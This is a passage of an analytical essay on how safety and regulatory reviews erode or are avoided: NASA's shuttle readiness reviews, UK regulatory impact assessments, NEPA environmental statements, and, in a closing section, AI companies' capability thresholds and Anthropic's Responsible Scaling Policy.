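Unlike the people in these experiments, who overlook the danger, NASA's engineers saw it, wrote it down and discussed it for years. The agency's Flight Readiness Review, which every space shuttle had to pass before launch, had four tiers and was open to challenges from other specialists. Each of the two shuttles that NASA lost had passed this review even though engineers already knew about the problem that would destroy it. For years before Challenger broke up in 1986, hot gas had been eroding the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. Foam had been falling off the fuel tank since the early flights, and in 2003 a piece struck Columbia's wing.

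Vaughan, a sociologist who had studied Challenger and then worked on the staff of the Columbia inquiry, compares the two accidents in *System Effects*. She describes a process she calls the normalisation of deviance. It began when the shuttle sustained damage that its design did not permit. Engineers analysed the damage, judged that the shuttle could tolerate it, and flew again. That decision set a precedent. When the same damage recurred, it seemed to confirm their analysis, because the shuttle was behaving as they had predicted. When somewhat worse damage also did no harm, they widened the range they regarded as normal.

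The warnings were hard to interpret. A flight with damage might be followed by several without, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some incidents were so unusual that nobody expected them to recur, while others became so common that they seemed routine. Vaughan emphasises that the staff were following the rules, and that this reassured them. Senior reviewers also depended on the project teams for information, and the safety office could not run its own tests, so a mistaken judgement at the bottom passed up through all four tiers.

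The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) shows how this changed the review. In October 2002 a large piece of foam came off a part of the tank called the bipod ramp and dented one of the boosters. At the review for the next flight, NASA's headquarters safety office presented an estimate of a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area, although nobody had fixed anything. The estimate left out three known losses by starting the count after them. It also counted flights without usable photographs as flights on which no foam had fallen. The Board went back through the images, found two losses that NASA had missed, and put the rate at about one flight in ten.

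Managers had classified every earlier loss of bipod foam that they knew of as an "in-flight anomaly", but they classified this one as an "action", a lower category that the next reviews did not have to discuss. They then postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after Columbia's flight. The documents from Columbia's readiness review don't mention the foam.

The 87 missions NASA flew between the two accidents without losing a shuttle were weak evidence that the foam was harmless. Even if each flight had carried a 1 in 100 risk of disaster, there would have been a 42% chance of all 87 avoiding one.

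Vaughan's account and the Board's are less independent than they look. According to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), she wrote most of the chapter in which the Board compares the accidents. The dates and classifications come from NASA's own documents, so they don't depend on her theory. A harder problem is that investigators traced the history of the two faults that ended in disaster. The shuttle had many other anomalies, and engineers may have been right to accept most of them. NASA did stop flying to repair problems it regarded as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. In the Board's view, the O-rings and the foam were different because engineers knew what was happening but never established why, so they had no good reason to expect the damage to stay within its past limits.

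### Near misses that pass for successes

The shuttle programme had received a much stronger warning in December 1988. Debris from a booster struck Atlantis during launch and left 707 marks on it. The commander later said that the shuttle "looked like it had been blasted by a shotgun". One heat-resistant tile had come off, and the heat of re-entry might have burned through the hull there if the tile had not been over a thick aluminium plate. NASA changed the material that had shed the debris and closed the matter before the next flight's review.

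Atlantis came back because of where the plate was, so its return was little evidence that a shuttle could survive such a strike. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers count near misses as successes because nothing bad happened, and so feel safer afterwards. They distinguish this feeling from the calculated risk. A manager may know that the odds haven't changed and still worry less about them.

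In later work with Cronin, they found that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. According to their summary, quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger the next time and take more risks. An event that visibly almost became a disaster can have the opposite effect. In the title of their paper, they write that near misses can "amplify or attenuate" risky decisions.

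False alarms don't always make people complacent. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes a study of South Carolina in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed the state and Hurricane Fran threatened it soon afterwards. The researchers looked for a "cry wolf" effect on evacuation and did not find one. Luck is easier to recognise when a hurricane changes course than when a shuttle lands safely after engineers have explained why it would.

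### Why prevention earns no credit

Budgets and careers also weaken a review. The title of Repenning and Sterman's *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001) comes from a remark by an engineer at a car company. They spent a decade studying how firms try to improve their processes, including more than a dozen detailed cases, and they describe a trap that starts with a delay.

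When managers demand more output, workers first put in longer hours. When they can't add more hours, they cut back on maintenance, training and documentation. Output rises immediately, but the harm from skipped maintenance appears months or years later, so managers conclude that pressure works. When breakdowns increase, staff must spend time on repairs, which leaves even less for prevention. The people who rescue the failing line get noticed and promoted, and they tend to promote others like themselves.

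Prevention can be cut back even after it succeeds. The chemical company Du Pont was spending 10 to 30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the best firms in its industry, but its equipment ran less of the time. Plants that adopted a planned maintenance programme cut their direct maintenance costs by an average of 20%, while costs at comparable plants rose by 7%. A member of the team behind the programme warned that once the problems went down, "people will be taken away from the effort" and the problems would return. Company-wide cuts then reduced the staff and limited the programme's growth. Repenning and Sterman were studying productivity, where a neglected machine breaks down fairly soon. When accidents are rare, neglect may not cause one until long after the manager responsible has left, so the incentive to cut prevention is probably stronger.

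Preventive work does better when people can measure what it prevents. Several American states have required factories to plan how they will reduce their use of toxic chemicals, without telling them which changes to make or how much pollution to cut. Using the national inventory of toxic releases, Bennear (2007) found in *Are management-based regulations effective?* that factories under such laws reduced their releases more than other factories did and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which uses differences in when states adopted their programmes, also found effects on toxic releases.

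Requiring firms to plan can thus change what they do, even when the law leaves the decisions to them. But factories report their toxic releases in pounds every year, so a manager can see what the planning has achieved. There is no such figure for disasters that didn't happen. If the benefits of a planning law shrank over time, the planning wouldn't necessarily have decayed, because a factory can make its cheapest improvements only once.

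### How long an accident revives attention

An accident raises the estimated risk again. Suppose the manager in the example drops her review after the 49th period and has an accident in the tenth period without it. With one accident in 59 periods, Laplace's rule gives a risk of 2/61, so she expects to lose about 1.6 per period without the review and brings it back. The review prevents further accidents, and after 40 more periods her estimate of the risk has fallen enough that she drops it a second time.

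NASA did much the same after Challenger. It stopped flying for 32 months, redesigned the booster joint and reviewed its whole list of critical parts. It began tracking anomalies over time, let engineers into every level of the readiness review and had astronauts sign the final approval to launch. NASA did pay closer attention at first. When Atlantis was hit in December 1988, on the second flight after the break, mission control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera the next day. But in 2003, managers who knew that foam had struck Columbia turned down requests for pictures of the wing.

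The Board's list of debris incidents shows roughly when things changed. Flights resumed in September 1988. In March 1992, three and a half years later, NASA for the first time launched a shuttle before resolving the debris anomaly from the previous flight. Later that year it was calling foam loss an "accepted risk". By the eve of the Columbia accident, the Board found, schedule pressure, a silent safety programme and too little concern about unexpected damage had all returned. This interval comes from one kind of problem at one agency, so it is not a general rule.

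It's also unclear how much of the decline came from forgetting. Vaughan writes that attention usually fades after an accident as daily work takes over, but that nobody can tell how much this happened at NASA. Some of the reforms were incomplete from the start. The Commission that investigated Challenger had wanted a central safety office with direct authority over all safety work, but NASA created the office without that authority. The shuttle programme then lost 40% of its purchasing power in about ten years, and managers cut safety staff along with other staff. If Challenger had been fresher in their minds, they might have kept those safety jobs for longer, but the programme would still have been short of money.

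## How reviews come too late or are never repeated: regulatory impact assessments

Governments can make rules before they finish reviewing them, whereas NASA could not launch a shuttle until its readiness review was over. British ministers can put a law before Parliament while officials are still estimating its effects, and a regulation stays in force even if nobody carries out the review legally required after five years.

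A regulatory impact assessment should start from a problem. According to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC Impact Assessments Room for Improvement*, officials consider ways to deal with the problem and analyse the effects of a new law once they have concluded they need one. The committee (RPC) consists of independent experts who rate these assessments for the British government.

In the *Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Bill Debate* (Hansard, 2023), Lord Hodgson, who had chaired the House of Lords committee that examines new regulations, said that a good impact assessment develops along with the policy. He said it also shows Parliament which methods ministers considered and why they picked one, and gives the people affected a chance to make their views known.

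Each of these uses has its own deadline. Ministers need the analysis before they choose, the people affected need it before the details are final, and Parliament needs it before the vote. An assessment that comes too late for ministers can still reach Parliament in time.

### How an assessment turns into a defence

Officials often begin a regulatory impact assessment only after a party has promised the law in its manifesto or a minister has announced it after a scandal. By then, nobody expects the government to choose anything else. Officials can still estimate what the law will cost, and their figures may lead to changes in some details, but the alternatives they describe are ones the government has already rejected.

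*The Many Uses of Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2012), by Claire Dunlop, Claudio Radaelli and colleagues, distinguishes four uses of assessments in British and European cases. An assessment can help officials choose or improve a policy, or communicate with the people affected. Its use is political when someone wants to strengthen their position or justify a decision, and perfunctory when officials produce it mainly because the rules demand one. Perfunctory use is largely symbolic and clearly a formality. Political use is harder to classify, because the analysis may be careful, and may decide whether a rule survives criticism, without having played any part in the choice of that rule.

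Some of those critics go to court. In March 2026 the Regulatory Policy Committee published a post on how rigorous assessments, and the committee's scrutiny of them, help departments defend against legal challenges. This is a sensible approach, since fear of losing a case may push departments to do the analysis properly. But they may also start writing for the court, as some American agencies did with their environmental statements.

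Outsiders can't see what a minister was thinking, but they can look at how seriously a department treated the alternatives. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026) covers 122 assessments since 2023. The committee found 30% of them unfit for purpose when departments first submitted them, and was particularly concerned about the reasons for the proposal and the choice of options. Those parts would suffer most if the decision came before the assessment, though they may also just be the hardest to write.

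### Falling ratings in Britain

The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) gives each assessment an overall verdict and rates four areas of it as good, satisfactory, weak or very weak. A rating of good or satisfactory means that the area gives enough support for a decision. The committee's *RPC examines how the quality of Government analysis has changed over time* (2025) compares how often areas were rated good or satisfactory in two periods.

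| Area of the assessment | Before April 2022 | Since April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the rule, and options | 84% | 71% |
| Cost-benefit analysis | 90% | 76% |
| Wider impacts | 75% | 59% |
| Plans for monitoring and evaluation | 63% | 71% |

These apparently large falls are based on few assessments. The data cover 174 assessments since 2020, but only about 32 seem to belong to the latest period, so chance could move each of the later percentages by around 15 points either way. Three falls together are more convincing than one, though they are not independent evidence because they come from the same documents. The government also brought in a new framework for assessments in 2023, so the RPC was not rating quite the same kind of document throughout.

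Other figures also point to a decline, at least from the late 2010s. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Government impact assessments increasingly poor quality and too late* (2023) reports that the RPC gave no assessment a final verdict of "not fit for purpose" between 2016 and 2020, but gave eight measures that verdict between 2021 and early 2023. The share that it sent back after the first submission rose from 18% to 40% within two years and then fell to 29%. These figures could reflect weaker assessments, a stricter RPC or both. However, Hodgson's committee, which reads the assessments for a different purpose, also thought that departments had done them much better before 2017.

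Only the plans for monitoring and evaluation, in which a department explains how it will find out whether the rule works, improved. The gain of eight points could easily be chance, but the RPC's 2026 figures are better still, with 84% of plans since 2023 rated good or satisfactory. Departments had little to lose by neglecting these plans, because a weak one does not count towards the overall verdict. It is not yet clear whether better plans will lead to more checks, since most of the checks planned since 2024 won't fall due until about 2029, and departments have a poor record with the older ones.

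### Laws that arrive before their assessments

Departments have to send the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) an impact assessment early enough for it to publish an opinion before the proposal reaches Parliament, but they often don't. According to the RPC's *Too many Impact Assessments are submitted late* (2025), some bills were in Parliament before the committee had received the assessment.

Late assessments keep members of Parliament waiting, and they can also arrive too late to be corrected. When an assessment arrives early, the RPC can return a poor one for more work, and most of those it returns come back good enough to pass. If the department has already published the assessment, the RPC can only record that it failed. This happened with about 2% of the 122 assessments since 2023.

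An impact assessment may be of little use if it comes late, as happened with the regulation that made vaccination compulsory for care home staff in England. The government published the regulation in late June 2021 without an assessment, although many people feared that staff would resign rather than be vaccinated. When Hodgson's committee questioned the minister in July, he promised to provide one, but it did not arrive until November. By then, Hodgson told the Lords, everybody "had been vaccinated or had not been", so it was too late to use the assessment to judge whether the rule was worth the possible loss of staff.

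Another minister, from the transport department, was asked about a missing assessment for changes to driving licences. He replied that its absence had caused no delay, "because the regulations went through without the impact assessment". He was right, but if a rule can go ahead without its review, the review can't delay a bad rule either.

A third case was later presented as a success. The Home Office planned to license a chemical that some people take as a drug, believing that 65 firms used it. The true figure was closer to 7,500. Hodgson told the Lords in 2023 that the impact assessment had revealed the mistake, and he cited the case as an example of the system working. But five months earlier his own committee, the House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, had reported in *Why the government's impact assessment system is failing Parliament and the public* (2022) that an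 industry body supplied the correct figure and that the Home Office withdrew the scheme the day before it was due to start. The earlier account is more specific and probably more reliable. If so, the industry caught the error at the last moment, and an assessment published in good time would have let it do so sooner.

In November 2022 the RPC promised to publish a statement whenever a measure reached Parliament without the opinion that should have accompanied it, hoping that the publicity would encourage better behaviour. By February 2025 it thought that late assessments had, if anything, become more common. The Department for Business and Trade, which sponsors the RPC, was then the worst offender, with four.

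By November 2025 the official list, *RPC statements explaining missing impact assessments and opinions*, contained 20 measures. Ten date from after the change of government in July 2024, including major bills on employment rights, renting and planning. That cluster is unsurprising because new governments introduce many bills quickly, but the list shows that both main parties have introduced measures with assessments or opinions missing.

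### Who could refuse a late assessment

Lord Callanan, the minister formerly in charge of the system, told Hodgson's committee that "we have no statutory means of enforcing the writ of impact assessments" and that he relied on peer pressure. Elsewhere in his evidence, which UK Parliament published, he said that ministers in each department decide whether to produce an assessment, and that it was up to Parliament to hold them responsible.

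Parliament could in principle refuse to consider a measure until its assessment arrived, but the government usually has a majority in the House of Commons and controls most of its timetable, so the government would have to vote to delay its own law. Hodgson proposed an amendment that would have made waiting for the assessment compulsory for regulations made under one bill. He summed it up as "no impact assessment, no regulation".

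His amendment would have given the assessment a real trigger, but it could also have produced more hurried documents. At the Ontario hospital that refused to accept an empty box, staff ticked the box without holding the debrief. A department could similarly meet a deadline with a rushed assessment, and somebody would still have to judge its quality.

### Whether late analysis is still useful

A fair reply to these complaints is that a late assessment can still be useful. A bill can spend months in Parliament, and members can amend it along the way. An assessment that arrives a few weeks after the bill is too late to inform ministers' choice of policy, but it can show members which clause will be expensive. The RPC also finishes its scrutiny of late assessments and publishes its opinion afterwards.

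The reply is much weaker for regulations that ministers make under powers in an existing Act, known as secondary legislation. Parliament can almost never amend these regulations, only accept or reject them whole, and it rarely rejects one. In one case Sinclair cites from the Lords committee's report, the assessment arrived six months after the committee had considered the regulation. More worryingly, Sinclair concludes that a missing assessment may mean the policy itself is underdeveloped, because most of the assessment would already exist if officials had compared the options properly.

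According to Cave and Gibson, governments also increasingly use this kind of legislation for matters of policy or principle, because it has the same force as an Act and faces far less scrutiny. This makes it hard for even a conscientious department to assess the impact at the right time. Officials can only guess at the costs while Parliament is debating the Act, because the details don't exist yet, and by the time the details appear, Parliament has already approved the main idea.

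Even a very late assessment has one remaining use, which is to record what the department expected to happen. That forecast helps only if someone compares it with the results a few years later.

### The same problem in New Zealand and Brussels

In New Zealand, the Cabinet decides on proposed regulatory changes and requires an analysis of them, but some proposals still reach it without one. This suggests that Britain's difficulty doesn't come only from having an outside committee that ministers can ignore. The Ministry for Regulation's *Review shows room for improvement in the regulatory impact analysis system* (2025) covers January 2023 to March 2025. It found that most ministerial portfolios met the Cabinet's requirements, but a significant number of proposals had no analysis, over several years and across many portfolios. Of the analyses that were done, a shrinking share fully met the quality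 standard and a growing share met it only in part.

So decision-makers have to be willing to wait for the analysis, even when they asked for it themselves, but ministers who want a policy have little reason to send it back to a colleague over incomplete paperwork.

The European Commission also has rules that provide for impact assessments and public consultation on important legislative proposals. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about the European Union's institutions, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared several proposals that the Commission called urgent. One was its first "Omnibus" package, which would reduce companies' duties to report on and address their environmental and social effects. The Commission did no impact assessment for it and gave its own departments less than a day, over a weekend, to comment on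 the draft.

Anjinho accepted that the Commission must sometimes act fast, but she objected that it had set its own rules aside without properly justifying the urgency. Urgency is a hard argument to resist at the time, whether the deadline belongs to a legislature or to a company about to release an AI model, because the drawbacks of waiting are obvious and the value of the missing analysis is unknown. Cutting reporting duties in the Omnibus case may have been a good idea, but a government needs an assessment to understand the effects of removing a rule as much as it does when adding one.

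### Checks that never happen

The post-implementation review should check the first assessment's predictions against what happened. The department asks whether the rule met its objectives, whether it had unintended effects and whether the country still needs it. A 2015 law generally requires British departments to do this within five years for regulations with significant effects on business.

The RPC found that only 40% of these reviews were on time in 2021. An official told Hodgson's committee that between 25% and 40% of the regulations that needed a review were getting one, while Callanan later put the figure at 72%. The committee itself found that nearly half had no review. Some of the disagreement may come from whether people count late reviews, but the government's figures differ by more than a factor of two, which suggests it has not been keeping close track.

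The environment department, Defra, had an especially bad record. Local Government Lawyer's *Regulator criticises Government departments for failing to hold post-implementation reviews* reports that the Office for Environmental Protection, a public watchdog, found that 49 of Defra's 56 required reviews were late or missing. The other seven were not yet due, so Defra had missed every deadline so far.

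Defra explained that it had put its resources into leaving the European Union and responding to the pandemic. That is believable, since the first reviews under the 2015 law fell due in 2020. But leaving the Union also made the reviews more useful, because the government was deciding which inherited environmental laws to keep and lacked evidence about how well they worked. The bill it used to do this, which was under debate when Hodgson spoke, exempted the regulations made under it from later review. The RPC had already rated the bill's impact assessment not fit for purpose.

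Criticism did have an effect at Defra. The minister promised Parliament that the department would clear its backlog of overdue reviews by the end of 2024. It published 64 reviews in just over two years, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Defra improves performance on Post Implementation Reviews, but other departments lag behind* (2025). It missed the deadline, and ten reviews were still overdue in April 2025, but it has since caught up.

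In April 2025 the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) tried the same approach on all departments. Its league table, published in *RPC publishes league table of departments lagging on regulatory evaluation* (2025), listed 85 overdue reviews, more than 40% of them at the Department for Transport. The RPC also wrote to the top civil servants of the eight worst departments and asked them to commit to catching up. By December the total had fallen to 47, according to the RPC's *Post-implementation reviews* (2025). Most of the fall was at the Department for Transport, where overdue reviews dropped from 36 to nine.

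The number of overdue reviews then stopped falling. *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (Regulatory Policy Committee, 2026) reports that it was still 47 in May 2026, because new reviews were becoming overdue as fast as departments finished old ones. By November it was down to 40. *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations* (Gibson, 2026) lists four bodies with six overdue reviews each. Gibson, who chairs the committee and co-wrote the paper on secondary legislation, notes that Transport had finished seven of the nine reviews on its May list, but another four had since passed their deadlines.

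These totals include some reviews that hardly matter. One regulation on the Treasury's overdue list is examined every year by a financial stability committee. Another overdue review, at the energy department, concerned fracking, which was under a moratorium. But the government's tracker, *Post-implementation reviews outstanding across government 2015 to 2025* (2025), also lists overdue reviews of regulations on nuclear installations and offshore safety.

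Even a completed review may go unused. In June 2026 the Regulatory Policy Committee wrote that reviews too often find a regulation working less well than it should, "and yet nothing changes". Clearing the backlog could therefore turn some overdue reviews into formalities.

### Why a date is not enough

Departments get a reminder 12 months before each review is due, so forgetfulness can't explain many of the late or missing reviews. A better explanation is that missing the date has no immediate consequence. The regulation stays in force, firms keep obeying it, and officials have other work with deadlines that somebody will notice. Surgical teams skip sign-out for a similar reason.

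A law could prompt a review by making the regulation expire unless the department carries one out. That would get attention, but useful protections could lapse whenever a department fell behind. It might not produce good reviews, either. The bill that Hodgson wanted to amend set a deadline of 31 December for decisions on inherited European law, and he expected officials to make those decisions quickly and under pressure.

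It is also unclear who is responsible for an overdue review. In evidence published by UK Parliament, the official Christopher Carr told the Lords committee that every department has a "better regulation unit" that deals with the assessment system. But after five years, the people who wrote the regulation may have left, and sometimes the ministry itself no longer exists. The science department promised to clear its overdue reviews by April 2026 but missed the deadline, and that summer the government split it between two new departments. One of them, responsible for culture and digital policy, inherited three overdue reviews.

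The department has little to gain from carrying out a review. Kingman and Vadera (2026), in *Taming Leviathan*, point out that the costs of regulation fall on businesses, consumers and public services rather than on the department's own budget. A review takes up the department's staff time, while most of the savings from a better rule go to others. The review may also show that the department's original estimates were wrong.

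Departments also face no penalty for late reviews beyond a letter and a low place in a public table. These measures have worked better than one might expect. The energy department missed two of its own deadlines but had cleared its whole list by November 2026. The housing ministry promised to finish by that month but still had six reviews overdue, the same number as in May. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have happened without the table.

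Publicity seems to have helped with overdue reviews but did nothing for late assessments, most likely because submitting assessments on time demands more of ministers. A department can clear a backlog of reviews by giving a few officials the time to do it, and no minister loses anything. To submit an assessment on time, a minister may have to hold back a bill that the government wants to announce, which is worse for the minister than a critical statement on the RPC's website.

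The government has since restored the Better Regulation Executive and in November 2026 appointed William Sargent to chair it, with the aim of cutting the administrative burden on business by 25%, according to Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026). With this backing, the executive could press departments to finish their reviews, which Gibson already presents as a way to find rules that hold back growth. But reviews also need to be able to identify rules that are too weak. If departments treat reviews as a search for savings, they may complete many more of them and still learn little about whether the rules keep anyone safe.

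## How people avoid triggering a costly review: environmental statements and AI thresholds

A British department with a missing assessment may at least end up on a public list. An American agency can often skip a full environmental review without breaking any rule, because it decides whether its own project is harmful enough to need one. Similarly, AI companies decide whether their own new models are dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards.

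### From exclusion to full statement

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) is short and originally set out no procedure. The procedure comes from regulations that the Council on Environmental Quality adopted in 1978, according to law professor Daniel Mandelker's *The National Environmental Policy Act: A Review of Its Experience and Problems* (2010).

1. The agency checks whether the project belongs to a category that normally has no significant effect on the environment. If it does, the project is a "categorical exclusion" and needs no further study.
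2. If it doesn't, the agency usually writes an environmental assessment. This short document estimates the project's effects and decides whether they are significant.
3. If they are not, the agency publishes a "finding of no significant impact" and the review ends.
4. If they are, the agency must write an environmental impact statement, which describes the expected harm and compares the project with alternatives. The agency then publishes a record of its decision.

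The trigger for the full study is therefore the single word "significant", and the agency that wants the project decides whether the word applies.

Agencies have good reason to dread the last step. Connecticut's transportation department spent 12 years on the environmental review of a new expressway. In 1989 the Army Corps of Engineers refused the department a permit to fill 77 acres of wetland, partly because the state could widen the existing highway instead. The state decided to restart its review.

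Few projects require a full statement. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office published an estimate by the Council on Environmental Quality that about 95% of reviews were exclusions, less than 5% were short assessments and less than 1% were full statements. These figures are rough because agencies generally don't count their exclusions. The Council's 1997 study had better data on the other two levels. Agencies were writing about 50,000 assessments a year, compared with an average of 508 full statements. The 508 overstates the number of projects because it includes drafts, revisions and supplements.

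Most government actions are too small to need a full statement, so these numbers don't show that agencies are avoiding the law. The trend is more suggestive of avoidance. The yearly count of full statements fell from about 2,000 in 1973 to 608 in 1995, while short assessments became the usual form of review. But some of that fall may come from sensible efforts to avoid repeating work. The Bureau of Land Management, for example, combined its land-use plans with full statements, so later projects in the same area needed only a much shorter analysis.

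### How a promise replaces the full statement

An agency often discovers during the short assessment that its project would do significant harm. It can then write the full statement or change the project. If a new road would destroy a wetland, the agency might move the road, make it narrower or promise to create another wetland elsewhere. Once it concludes that the remaining harm won't be significant, it can issue a "mitigated" finding of no significant impact without writing the full statement.

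The Council on Environmental Quality was slow to accept this practice, advising agencies in 1981 that such measures did not remove the need for a full statement. Courts allowed it anyway, agencies used it more and more, and the Council officially approved it in *Appropriate Use of Mitigation and Monitoring* (2011). By then Mandelker was calling it the "strategy of choice". He also repeats a claim that agencies adopt it 90% of the time, but it is unclear what the 90% is a share of.

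A mitigated finding depends on two forecasts: that the agency will keep its promise and that the promised measure will work. Someone has to go back later to check either one, and the Council on Environmental Quality found in 1997 that not all agencies did so. At a regional meeting the Council held in 2003, several panellists said the people responsible for monitoring such measures were "rarely identified or easily held accountable".

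When nobody checks whether a replacement wetland worked, the official who writes the next assessment may assume that a new wetland makes up for an old one because the previous assessment assumed it. A measure that never works can stay in use for decades this way. Bradley Karkkainen's *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (2002), which Mandelker cites, recommended a monitoring programme to track what happens after agencies finish their environmental studies.

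US Army regulations required promised measures to appear as a line in the project's budget. If the measures were not funded, the Army had to evaluate the project again and reconsider whether its effects were significant, which could lead to the full review that the promise had avoided.

In its 2011 guidance, the Council on Environmental Quality similarly recommended that all agencies describe each promise in measurable terms, make funding and permits conditional on it, and promise nothing they lacked the authority or money to carry out. However, the guidance was not legally enforceable, and the Council issued it more than 20 years after first saying it would.

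### Avoidance or real improvement

Critics see the mitigated finding as a way around the law. Some participants in the Council's 1997 study thought agencies used it only to save the time and expense of a full statement. The shorter assessment is likely to involve weaker science, fewer alternatives and little or no public involvement, and many agencies did not invite comments on their assessments. Agencies can also miss harm that builds up over many individually minor projects.

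But the same practice can also protect the environment, in principle more than a full statement would. When an agency moves a road to stay below the trigger, the road does less damage. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1989 that NEPA imposes no general duty to reduce harm, so an agency that writes a full statement may describe the destruction of a wetland in detail and then go ahead with it. An agency that relies on a mitigated finding has at least committed itself to doing less damage.

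The Council on Environmental Quality wrote that the growing use of short assessments was often good for the environment overall, but warned that agencies might be using them to escape scrutiny. Most studies of NEPA as a whole find a moderately positive effect, according to Mandelker. He considers Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984) the most careful of these. Taylor studied the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service, and found that the effect depended on how much independence and influence an agency's environmental analysts had, and on pressure from inside and outside the agency.

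None of this shows how often agencies kept the promises behind their mitigated findings. Finding out would require visiting a sample of finished projects, because the paperwork looks the same whether or not an agency followed through. The critics have a stronger case on public involvement, since residents who never had a chance to comment were left out of the decision even if the agency keeps its promises.

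### Courts and central rules lose their force

Lawsuits gave agencies a reason not to end a review too early. Mandelker finds some signs that Congress had expected agencies to judge their own compliance, but courts took an active part. The Council reported in its 1997 study that the most common cause of conflict and litigation under NEPA was an agency's decision to write a short assessment rather than a full statement.

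This outside enforcement weakened in 2025. In February, following an executive order by President Trump, the Council announced that it was withdrawing its regulations. The levels of review survive because Congress wrote them into the law in 2023, but each agency now relies on its own procedures for applying them instead of common regulations. This gives the agencies that propose projects more say over what triggers a full review.

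In May the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The agency that approved the line had written a full statement, but opponents argued that it should also have studied the extra drilling and refining the line might encourage. The Court ruled unanimously that it did not have to. The Court also told judges to defer to agencies' reasonable choices about how broadly and deeply to study a project, and said that a flaw in a statement does not necessarily invalidate the approval.

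The case concerned a full statement, but agencies that stop at a short assessment will probably cite it too. The ruling could make agencies either more or less likely to avoid full statements. If they no longer need thousands of pages to survive a lawsuit, a full statement takes less work and they have less reason to avoid it. But a judge is also less likely to rule against an agency that wrongly avoids one.

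### When avoiding a review pays

Let C be the cost that an organisation saves by staying below the trigger, p the chance that someone detects that it should have done the full review, and F the penalty if they do. If only money matters, the organisation gains by avoiding the review whenever C is greater than p × F.

Suppose that avoiding a review saves $13.5 million and the chance of detection is 5%. The penalty has to exceed $270 million ($13.5 million divided by 0.05) to cancel out the saving. These figures are invented, but the necessary penalty does grow quickly when few people are checking.

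| Chance of detection | Penalty that would offset a saving of $13.5 million |
|---|---|
| 5% | $270 million |
| 10% | $135 million |
| 25% | $54 million |
| 50% | $27 million |

When an agency is caught avoiding an environmental statement, courts normally send it back to do the work properly rather than fine it. If that were the only consequence, avoidance would always make financial sense, since the agency would keep its $13.5 million 95 times out of 100 and otherwise spend what it should have spent originally. The deterrent is delay, which gets expensive if a judge halts a project after construction has started.

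The same calculation shows why follow-up matters so much for promised mitigation. Suppose a promised wetland would cost $4 million to build and the penalty for not building it is $50 million. If the chance of detection is 5%, the expected penalty is $2.5 million, so breaking the promise is cheaper. If inspectors double the chance to 10%, the expected penalty rises to $5 million, and building the wetland is cheaper. The agency avoids the full statement in both cases, but the environment benefits only if the wetland is built.

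The calculation leaves out that many officials care about wetlands, that few of them know the odds of detection, and that some avoidance is lawful, so there is nothing to detect. Still, it suggests that a more thorough review can backfire, because every added requirement raises C and gives people more reason to stay below the trigger.

People have less reason to avoid a full review if it is less burdensome, and agencies can lighten the burden without weakening the review. Pennsylvania's transportation department brought the agencies involved together early on three highway projects. According to the Council on Environmental Quality, this cut environmental approval time by nearly 70%, from an average of 5.6 years.

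### Pressure to find that a model is not dangerous

A capability threshold in an AI company's safety framework works much like the word "significant" in NEPA, and the company usually decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky gives an unusually frank account of making such decisions. He works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and led the drafting of the third version of its safety framework. The previous version had a threshold for models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons beyond a certain level, and another for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross them within two years.

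People at Anthropic generally understood that the company would then have to protect its model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore badly damage the company. He also thought it would bring the public little benefit, because other developers would carry on.

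As a result, Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities" and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

His description of the pressure is credible because it is awkward for an employee to publish. He had some reason to emphasise it, though, since he had been pushing for about a year to change the policy and the pressure was one of his arguments. His view that the close decisions were reasonable is weaker evidence, because he advised on how the company carried out the policy, and people who work under pressure are not the best judges of whether they gave in to it. An outsider would need the test results behind each close decision to check his view.

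Anthropic has acted on one of its own triggers while the evidence was unclear. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 protections, which include filters to stop people from using its models to make chemical and biological weapons, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

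A company determined to avoid the trigger could have cited that uncertainty as a reason to wait. Anthropic's decision in 2025 therefore shows that it would accept a substantial burden. But the ASL-3 protections were achievable with a great deal of work, whereas the next level seemed to require a halt, so the decision doesn't show that Anthropic would have accepted a ruinous burden.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, also consider the incentive a real problem. An escape clause in the old framework allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. Williams and Freund point out that relying on this clause would also have tempted the company to argue that a new model added little to the existing risk even if it added a lot.

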